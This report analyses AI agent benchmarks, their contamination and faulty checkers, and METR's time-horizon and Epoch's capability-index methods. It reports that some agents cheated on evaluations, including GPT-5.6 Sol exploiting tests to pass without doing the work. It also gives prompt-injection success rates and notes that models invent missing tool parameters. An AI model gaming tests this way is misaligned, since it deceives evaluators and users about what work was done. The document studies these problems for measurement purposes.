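The 20.6% counts only workflows that the agent completed in full, while the 72.6% includes partial credit. An agent that gets nine of a workflow's ten parts right but saves the file in the wrong folder might score 90% with partial credit and zero without it. A 72.6% average with partial credit could therefore come with a full-completion rate anywhere from zero to 72.6%. The tasks also differ, since Digitalic reports that OpenAI ran Astra on a subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works offline.

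Like-for-like comparisons show smaller and more believable gains. By OpenAI's measure, Astra scored about seven points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. For full completion, a Snorkel AI leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at 44.3% with maximum effort and a 500-step limit. That is more than double the result for Opus 4.8, though the two scores are comparable only if both runs had similar limits.

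The table gathers the scores. A dash means that no comparable figure is available.

| Benchmark | People | Early score | Later score | Run or harness behind the later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | – | about 20% (mid-2024) | 93.9% (Claude Mythos Preview, 2026) | Anthropic's own figure |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | – | 23.3% | 80.3% (2026, eight months later) | OpenAI names no harness |
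| Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 | – | under 65% (version 2.0) | 91.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, June 2026, version 2.1) | OpenAI's run, several agents at once |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | – | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, mid-2026) | 42.7% (Claude Opus 5, 2026) | Leaderboard at Snorkel AI |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 57.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, OpenAI's run) | 67.2% (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026) | Artificial Analysis' run |
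| WebArena | 78.2% | about 14% (2023) | 74.3% (early 2026) | WebArena leaderboard |
| GAIA | 92% | about 20% (January 2025) | 74.5% (September 2025) | Holistic Agent Leaderboard |
| τ-bench, one attempt | – | – | 70.2% (Claude Opus 4.5, early 2026) | τ-bench leaderboard |
| OSWorld | 72.4% | 12% at most | 66.3% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Collected by Epoch AI |
| OSWorld 2.0, full completion | – | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026) | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5, 2026) | Maximum effort, 500 steps |

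### How agents fail

Developers cannot learn from a pass rate why runs failed, so *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of failed attempts. The team works at Surge AI, which built the test environment, a simulated online shop for computer parts. A dozen models each attempted 150 customer-support tasks with no limit on tool calls, and a language model graded the results against human-written criteria. GPT-5.2 scored highest at 61%, six tasks ahead of GPT-5 at 57%.

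The researchers sorted the failures into five levels. At the lowest level, a model uses a tool wrongly. When asked to find gold-tier customers with urgent tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro searched for a customer whose ID was "gold". At the next level, a model plans badly. For a product recall, two models put the product's name in a field that required its number, instead of looking up the number first.

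Adaptability comes third, and it separated strong models from middling ones. In one task, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database spelled "VortexLabs". Three models got an empty result and told the customer the shop did not carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched by product name instead.

At the fourth level, a model fails to stay consistent with the information it has been given. Kimi K2 Turbo had the current date, September 2025, in its instructions, but it searched orders from August 2024 and presented the result as being from August 2025.

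The strongest models mostly failed at the fourth level and the fifth, which is common sense. In one task, GPT-5 had to find tickets that belonged under "returns". One customer wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived a few hours earlier, which meant the goods would have to be sent back, but GPT-5 did not move the ticket to "returns". Another customer asked about graphics cards and added that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim. GPT-5 mistook this for a request to change the name.

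Ritchie and colleagues did not count how many failures fell at each level, so their ranking of the levels is an impression from reading transcripts. The shop is also only one setting.

Albayaydh and colleagues drew on a wider base of 27 papers about 19 benchmarks, and several of their findings match Surge's. When a user leaves out a value that a tool needs, models tend to invent one instead of asking for it. Models also handle single requirements much better than several at once. On TravelPlanner, a test of trip planning under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a fully valid plan in 0.6% of cases, and the best system that used an external program to check its plans reached about 65%.

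Agents also do worse when the interaction is long. In one study, web agents succeeded in 40–50% of short tasks, but in fewer than 10% when the same tasks were placed within a long history of interaction. The agents lost track of the goal and repeated steps that had already failed. Splitting the work among several agents often helped little, because they misunderstood their roles or passed on incomplete information.

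The review also covers prompt injection, an attack in which hostile text on a web page or in an email contains instructions for the agent. Such attacks succeeded against GPT-4 in about 24% of test cases, and in about 47% when the attackers strengthened the wording.

Most of these percentages come from old models, and the review is also out of date. It gives 61.7% as the leading WebArena result and "above 50–60%" for SWE-bench Verified in 2026, both well below the scores in the table. The review finds the most credible progress in single tool calls, short web tasks and well-specified coding tasks.

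Newer results suggest that basic tool use has improved the most. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. At that score, malformed tool calls can have caused few failures.

Long tasks remain hard. Claude Opus 5 left more than half of the OSWorld 2.0 workflows incomplete, and GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that even a recent model depends on its harness to keep track of a long task. The Terminal-Bench team found that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on version 4.0, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and struggled to stay within its output limit.

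Models are also not fully reliable. On AA-AnalystAgent, a test with real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

The evidence on common sense is thinner. Digitalic reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to fill routine gaps from context and to ask when the answer could change the outcome. This training targets errors like the Sarah Kim one, but Digitalic's report only describes the training and doesn't measure its effect.

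### Leaked answers, faulty checkers and changing task sets

Contamination means that a model has seen test items, or their answers, in training. SWE-bench is prone to it because its issues and repairs are public and many AI developers train models on the same projects. OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these, the Django task django-14725, need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter in a release "around 4.1 or 4.2".

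OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every Verified item for up to 15 turns each. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from one fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of an issue and its full fix from the item's identifier alone. Because GPT-5 could see the official fixes, OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed them. The probes show that all three models had already seen some of the items, but not how many points this added to their scores, because OpenAI published only selected examples and no comparison with new problems of equal difficulty.

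Benchmark makers have several defences against leaked solutions. Terminal-Bench marks its data with a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the pages out of their training data, though this works only if they do so. It also removed two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public. Agents on version 3.0 may use the internet, but the makers instruct them not to look for solutions, which they call "surprisingly effective". Other makers keep their tasks private, as the company Cognition does with FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept the agent's change. However, outsiders cannot audit private tasks, and outside audits revealed the faults in SWE-bench Pro.

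Faulty checkers distort scores in both directions. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a re-analysis of the original SWE-bench in which one agent's score fell from about 12.5% to about 4% after correction for leaked solutions and weak tests. In another study they cite, stronger tests changed 25–41% of the leaderboard rankings. Human experts reviewed each Terminal-Bench 3.0 task, and the benchmark's makers ran three kinds of agent on it, including one that tries to cheat. They also moved the tests to a separate container, where the agent cannot tamper with them. METR, which measures how long a task agents can complete, has caught agents cheating in its tests too.

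A model's score can also vary with who runs the test. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported 88.0%, while R&D World reports that Anthropic got about 81% with a plain harness. Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a neutral harness, each with a margin of about two points. On the earlier version 2.0, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) lists it at 73.2% in Terminus 2. A developer that compares its own best figure with a rival's score in a neutral harness can show a lead of about ten points even if the two models are equally good.

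Benchmark scores are usually self-reported. Digital Applied found that 99 of the 100 entries on one SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were. Artificial Analysis and Vals AI run independent tests, and the Center for AI Safety tests every model with the same setup.

Changes to the task set cause errors that are harder to notice. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 34.4% of Terminal-Bench 3.0 and, in OpenAI's run, 37.3% of version 4.0, as Business Today's *OpenAI has announced GPT 6 Astra, says the “AGI era” has arrived* reports. The tasks and time limits had changed between the two versions. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show how to update earlier results: models must be run again if the first number changes, but regrading the old results is enough if only the second does. Version 4.1 needs only regrading, because it has the same 66 tasks as 4.0 with updated checkers.

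Even scores on the same version of a benchmark can cover different tasks. In November OpenAI claimed that Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK points out that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Those nine make up 7.4% of the test, enough to affect a lead of that size.

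### What a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Terminal-Bench applies a strict version of this idea to individual tasks, retiring a task once every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts. Under this rule, it retired only two of the 74 tasks in version 3.0.

Saturation is evidence of ability. When most frontier models pass nearly all of a set of well-built tasks, agents can do that kind of work under the test's conditions, which they could not do when the test was new. But a near-perfect score on one test does not carry over to a harder test of the same kind. Terminal-Bench ran six models on both version 2.1 and version 3.0. They scored between 74.6% and 83.8% on the old version and between 14.3% and 33.8% on the new one. Claude Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9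 points on the old version and by 12.7 on the new one. Grok 4.5 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on the old version but behind it on the new one.

Scores that level off near a benchmark's maximum are also poor evidence that progress has slowed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, which led OpenAI to ask whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. The test caused at least some of them. On SWE-bench Pro, scores rose by 57 points in eight months, though that test was also faulty.

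When a benchmark saturates, developers switch to newer ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, features Agents' Last Exam, FrontierCode 2.0 and a scientific offshoot of Terminal-Bench. Scores on these tests can still rise, but each test starts a new series, and a percentage on one has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. A saturated benchmark can show when agents mastered a certain kind of task, but not how fast they improved afterwards.

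## Measuring agents by the length of task they complete

Scores on successive benchmarks do not form a single series, so tracking agents over several years requires a common unit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. An agent's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

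*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure. It is based on two observations in METR's post of the same title (2025). Agents seem to fail more often because they cannot string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any single step. The time human experts take on a task also strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

### From timed humans to a horizon

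METR first collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, has a clear goal and comes with a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the remaining steps.

METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, its length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

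METR first tries each model on a small development set to choose a harness and fix spurious failures. It then starts six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, with limits on tokens and time. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff to look for runs in which the agent cheated. Several people review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success:

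P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by β.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%. The same formula gives the other values:

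| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Solving the formula for *t* gives a horizon of *h* × 2^(−ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))/β) for any other success rate *q*. For this agent, the horizon is about 48 minutes at 80% success, about 8 minutes at 95%, and just over one minute at 99%.

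METR does not report time horizons at a 99% success rate. To do so, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human completion times are hard to get. Broken tasks would also matter much more. If one task in a hundred had a faulty checker that rejected correct work, even a perfect agent would succeed only 99% of the time.

The ratio between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β. If β is the same for every model, the two horizons grow at the same rate, and METR has found very similar trends for them. Individual models can depart from this pattern. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% figure was about the same as for older models, so Opus 4.5 had improved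 on long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, which gives a flatter curve than in the example above.

A flat curve also makes the 50% horizon harder to estimate precisely. If an agent's success rate at its estimated horizon is actually 60%, not 50%, the true horizon is 1.6 times as long as the estimate when β is 0.6, and twice as long when β is 0.4.

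### How to read a horizon

A four-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work an agent can complete and does not directly measure how long the agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

An agent may succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks the agent reliably completes can get far more out of it than the 50% figure suggests.

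The human times are for capable people who are new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the code may be much faster, by as much as ten times according to an estimate Naam cites in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At that speed, a task METR lists at 12 hours could take them little more than an hour.

The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given what the programmer has already tried.

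In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in horizons outside software, but their lengths differed greatly between fields. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a separate series for cyber tasks. Its May 2026 results were above the earlier trend. When the institute fitted a trend to METR's 80% horizons for comparison, it got a doubling time of 4.2 months.

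### Horizons from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

METR's published figures come from several versions of the measurement. It released the original task suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), in March 2025 and a larger one, TH1.1, in January 2026. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that keeps estimates from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

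The table lists the two sets of TH1.1 figures separately. The earlier set comes from METR's January release, with 95% intervals in brackets. The later set, except for the last row, comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which rounds the figures.

| Model | 50% horizon before the correction | 50% horizon after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 4 minutes |
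| o1 (December 2024) | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes (32–106) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 minutes (58–170) | – |
| o3 | 121 minutes (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes (117–480) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | 12 hours (5–66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | – | at least 16 hours |

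METR calculates the intervals by bootstrapping. It draws new samples at random from its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains most of the results. The intervals therefore show how much a horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks. Two models that attempt the same tasks share much of that uncertainty, so a comparison between them is more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest.

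To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The steeper the line, the shorter the doubling time. The result depends heavily on where the data start:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 | Growth per year at the TH1.1 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 7-fold |
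| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figures in the last column are calculated. The 197-day figure uses TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. All these doubling times predate the March correction.

Extrapolations depend heavily on the starting date chosen for the trend line. Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would grow in a year to about 19 hours at the slowest TH1.1 rate and about 93 hours at the fastest. The fastest rate is also based on the fewest models, and METR gives no interval for it.

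In the corrected figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings in 35 months. The doubling time is therefore 4.7 months (about 140 days), slightly longer than the 131 days METR found for models since 2023. This estimate is rough because it uses only two endpoints, and the figure for Opus 4.6 is particularly uncertain, but it gives little support to a doubling time as short as 89 days for the whole period.

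METR also compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves on data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It saw no sign of a slowdown that would justify a curve that levels off. Its chart omits some important models because METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI. Its tracker listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a published horizon.

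### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

TH1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in TH1. METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The new tasks changed both the individual horizons and the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth, even though both trends were based on mostly the same models.

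The new doubling time lies within TH1's interval, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks and most of TH1.1's tasks were already in TH1. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it chose them without rigid selection criteria. A doubling time therefore depends on the suite of tasks used to measure it, and part of the apparent acceleration between TH1 and TH1.1 comes from the change of suite.

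METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effect of this move from that of the new tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR suspects that the harness and prompts there suited them a little better. On the new tasks the differences were small, with o3 having a horizon of 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The harness explains only a small share of the shift, although it can affect an individual model's result.

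### Too few tasks at the top

A time horizon can be measured well only if the suite includes tasks both shorter and longer than it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough to measure GPT-4, but by early 2026 agents could complete many of the longest ones.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released only two months earlier. But the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that covers about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR's David Rein, whom Lee quotes, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact.

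A simplified calculation shows that 31 long tasks, the number in TH1.1, can be too few to distinguish two agents even when one has twice the horizon of the other. If the agents have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and β is 0.6 for both, the formula gives them a 65% and a 77% chance of success on an eight-hour task. If all 31 tasks took exactly eight hours, and each agent attempted each task once, the standard error of the first agent's score would be about 9 percentage points, so the 12-point gap would be hard to distinguish from chance. Running each task six times helps less than using six times as many tasks would, because an agent often passes or fails the same task every time.

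The larger suite reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But models improved faster than METR could add tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The entry for Mythos Preview is best read as a lower bound.

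Marcus responded in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview had exhausted the suite only at the 50% level, and argued that plenty of room remains at 80% success. This is correct. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, and METR has both shorter and longer tasks than that. The 80% figure is therefore the better guide to the most recent models on TH1.1. Marcus also makes the stronger claim that the chart does not address reliable performance at all, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% series that has grown at a similar rate.

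Marcus also attributes much of the recent gain to better harnesses and to tools such as code interpreters, and doubts that larger models account for it. METR measures each model together with a harness, and may choose a different harness for each model, so its results cannot show whether he is right.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated in some runs by exploiting the test to get a passing score instead of doing the work. Depending on how METR scored those runs, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. METR did not consider the results robust.

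The highest of these figures is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule makes as much difference as a year and a half of progress.

An invented example shows how such a spread can arise. An agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks. It solves five honestly, fails two, and cheats on the other three. With β at 0.6, the success rate at eight hours leads to these horizons:

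| Treatment of the three cheated runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 of 10 | 8 hours |
| Leave them out | 5 of 7 | 23 hours |
| Count them as successes | 8 of 10 | 40 hours |

Each way of scoring a run in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting the run as a failure can understate the agent's ability, because it might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving the run out assumes that the agent would have done as well on that task as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do.

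The first treatment is the most sensible for a user who wants finished work. It gives GPT-5.6 Sol its lowest horizon, which is within the range that TH1.1 can measure. The two higher figures are far above the 16-hour limit, so they would be unreliable even if the agent had never cheated.

Cheating is another reason longer tasks alone cannot fix the measurement. A long task gives an agent more chances to find a flaw in the scoring, and reviewers must read much more to be sure that the agent did not cheat.

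### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative testers

Witkin makes the most sweeping criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He finds it hard to say what anyone can learn of substance from the measure. His main complaints are that METR's tasks are contrived and that the human times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

Witkin's complaint about the tasks has some support in the original paper, which lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program must be able to score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves other autonomous agents, as partners or competitors. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake.

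METR accepts that these differences matter. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR scored the results as a whole instead of with a program. METR also states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no algorithm can score. The disagreement is therefore about what the chart can still be used for, given these limits.

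Results from real work suggest that the allowance should be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), for example, reports that agents succeeded at 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, months after METR's chart had reached 16 hours.

Witkin objects partly to who the testers are. METR describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They do not represent programmers in general, but METR claims only to measure the time of skilled people. The small number of testers is a more serious weakness, especially at the task lengths current models have reached. METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1, and the times for the rest are estimates.

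METR's analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) instead carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

A systematic error could distort the estimates more. If METR's testers as a group were faster or slower than the intended expert by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every time horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, before counting any other source of error.

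The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor as well, which raises the line on METR's logarithmic chart without changing its slope. A small and unusual group of testers can therefore make the absolute horizons wrong while barely affecting the growth rate.

This no longer holds if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, for example, their times would be shorter than those the people who did the easy tasks would have needed, and the measured horizons of recent models would be too low. If each measured doubling represented 1.1 actual doublings, a doubling time of 131 days would become 119. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

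The length of a task may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

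Some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 took little improvement, because GPT-4 started near the bottom of the flat stretch and its successors crossed it in those years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart in 2025, are both above that stretch. Their horizons on TH1.1 were 60 and 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Growth on the harder stretch was thus rapid, but slower than the doubling every 89 days (about 2.9 months) that METR reported for models since 2024. The intervals for the two models are wide enough that this difference could be chance.

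Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon rose 180-fold on tasks of the same general kind, far more than a 2.3-fold error in human times or the flat stretch could produce. So none of this supports Witkin's conclusion that the chart shows almost nothing, though his objections do apply to anyone who takes "12 hours" to describe ordinary jobs.

### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), which METR published on 20 November 2026, assesses public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. It includes TH2, a new edition of the time horizon, and a separate statistical model called MCI.

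METR's new suite addresses the shortage of long tasks and some of the complaints about realism by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised by the gap.

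Longer tasks let a suite measure longer horizons, but their human times are harder to establish. If three people each attempt a 100-hour task, METR has to pay for 300 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and some of the people may fail. METR had measured human times for only a sixth of the long tasks in TH1.1, and the longest tasks in the new suite have estimated lengths. Errors in those estimates matter most for the newest models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks. They could therefore affect the doubling time as well as the horizons, whereas random errors spread evenly over all lengths would not affect the doubling time.

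Changing the task suite also makes horizons harder to compare over time. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks. TH2 differs more from TH1.1, so a new model's TH2 horizon and an old model's TH1.1 horizon do not belong on the same trend line unless METR has tested enough models on both suites.

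Second-hand reports put the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months (110 days), but this figure is provisional. It is shorter than the 131 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2023 and longer than the 89 days for models since 2024. Even if it is right, it would be evidence that the rapid growth of the past two years has continued, not that it has sped up again.

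## Combining many benchmarks into one rate of progress

METR's time horizon depends on a single suite of tasks and becomes unreliable once models can complete most of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Some of the benchmarks are easy and some hard, and they can be linked through the results of models tested on several of them. The index can therefore keep tracking progress after the best models reach near-maximum scores on any one benchmark.

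### How the index compares models that took different tests

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI likens it to chess ratings, which can describe both a player's strength and a puzzle's difficulty. In the index, each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope α. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

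expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, but models far above or below it all score near 100% or 0%. METR fits the same kind of S-shaped curve to task lengths.

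Suppose, in an invented case, that model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one. The easy benchmark has a difficulty of 135 and a slope of 0.10, and the hard one has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.20. A scores 62% and B scores 31%. Solving the equation for *C* gives each model's ability, which then predicts its score on the test it didn't take:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Ability |
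|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% (observed) | 12% (predicted) | 140 |
| B | 75% (predicted) | 31% (observed) | 146 |

B is the more capable model, although its only score is half of A's.

Those two scores are not enough to determine the difficulties and slopes, because the example has six unknowns. Estimating them also requires scores from other models tested on both benchmarks. If one of those models scored 68% on the easy benchmark and 18% on the hard one, for instance, that would show the second is harder, and several such models would show by how much. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with how noisy each benchmark is. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of ability. The calculation does not use release dates, developers or training compute, so any trend over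 time comes from the test results.

### What a point means

The equation depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would not change its predictions. Doubling every gap and halving every slope would not change them either. Epoch therefore sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two scores have no uncertainty, and the 90% interval around any other score describes that model's position relative to them. The scale has no maximum. It also has no meaningful zero, so the scores do not imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

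Scores for old models can change without anyone retesting the models. If several new models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the fit may raise its estimated difficulty, which raises the estimated ability of older models that did well on it. OpenAI's o1, for example, has a score of 142.3 in one edition of Epoch AI's data and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI also says it may revisit the two fixed points. A trend should therefore use scores from a single edition.

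Epoch does not say in its overview how much of the index rests on tests of agents. Counting the agentic benchmarks would not show this, because Epoch sets no weights by hand. A benchmark's influence on a model's score depends on its slope, its noise and whether it can distinguish between models of similar ability to that one. The share could therefore differ between GPT-4 and a model from 2026. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and the software engineering index is probably the better guide for someone interested in coding agents.

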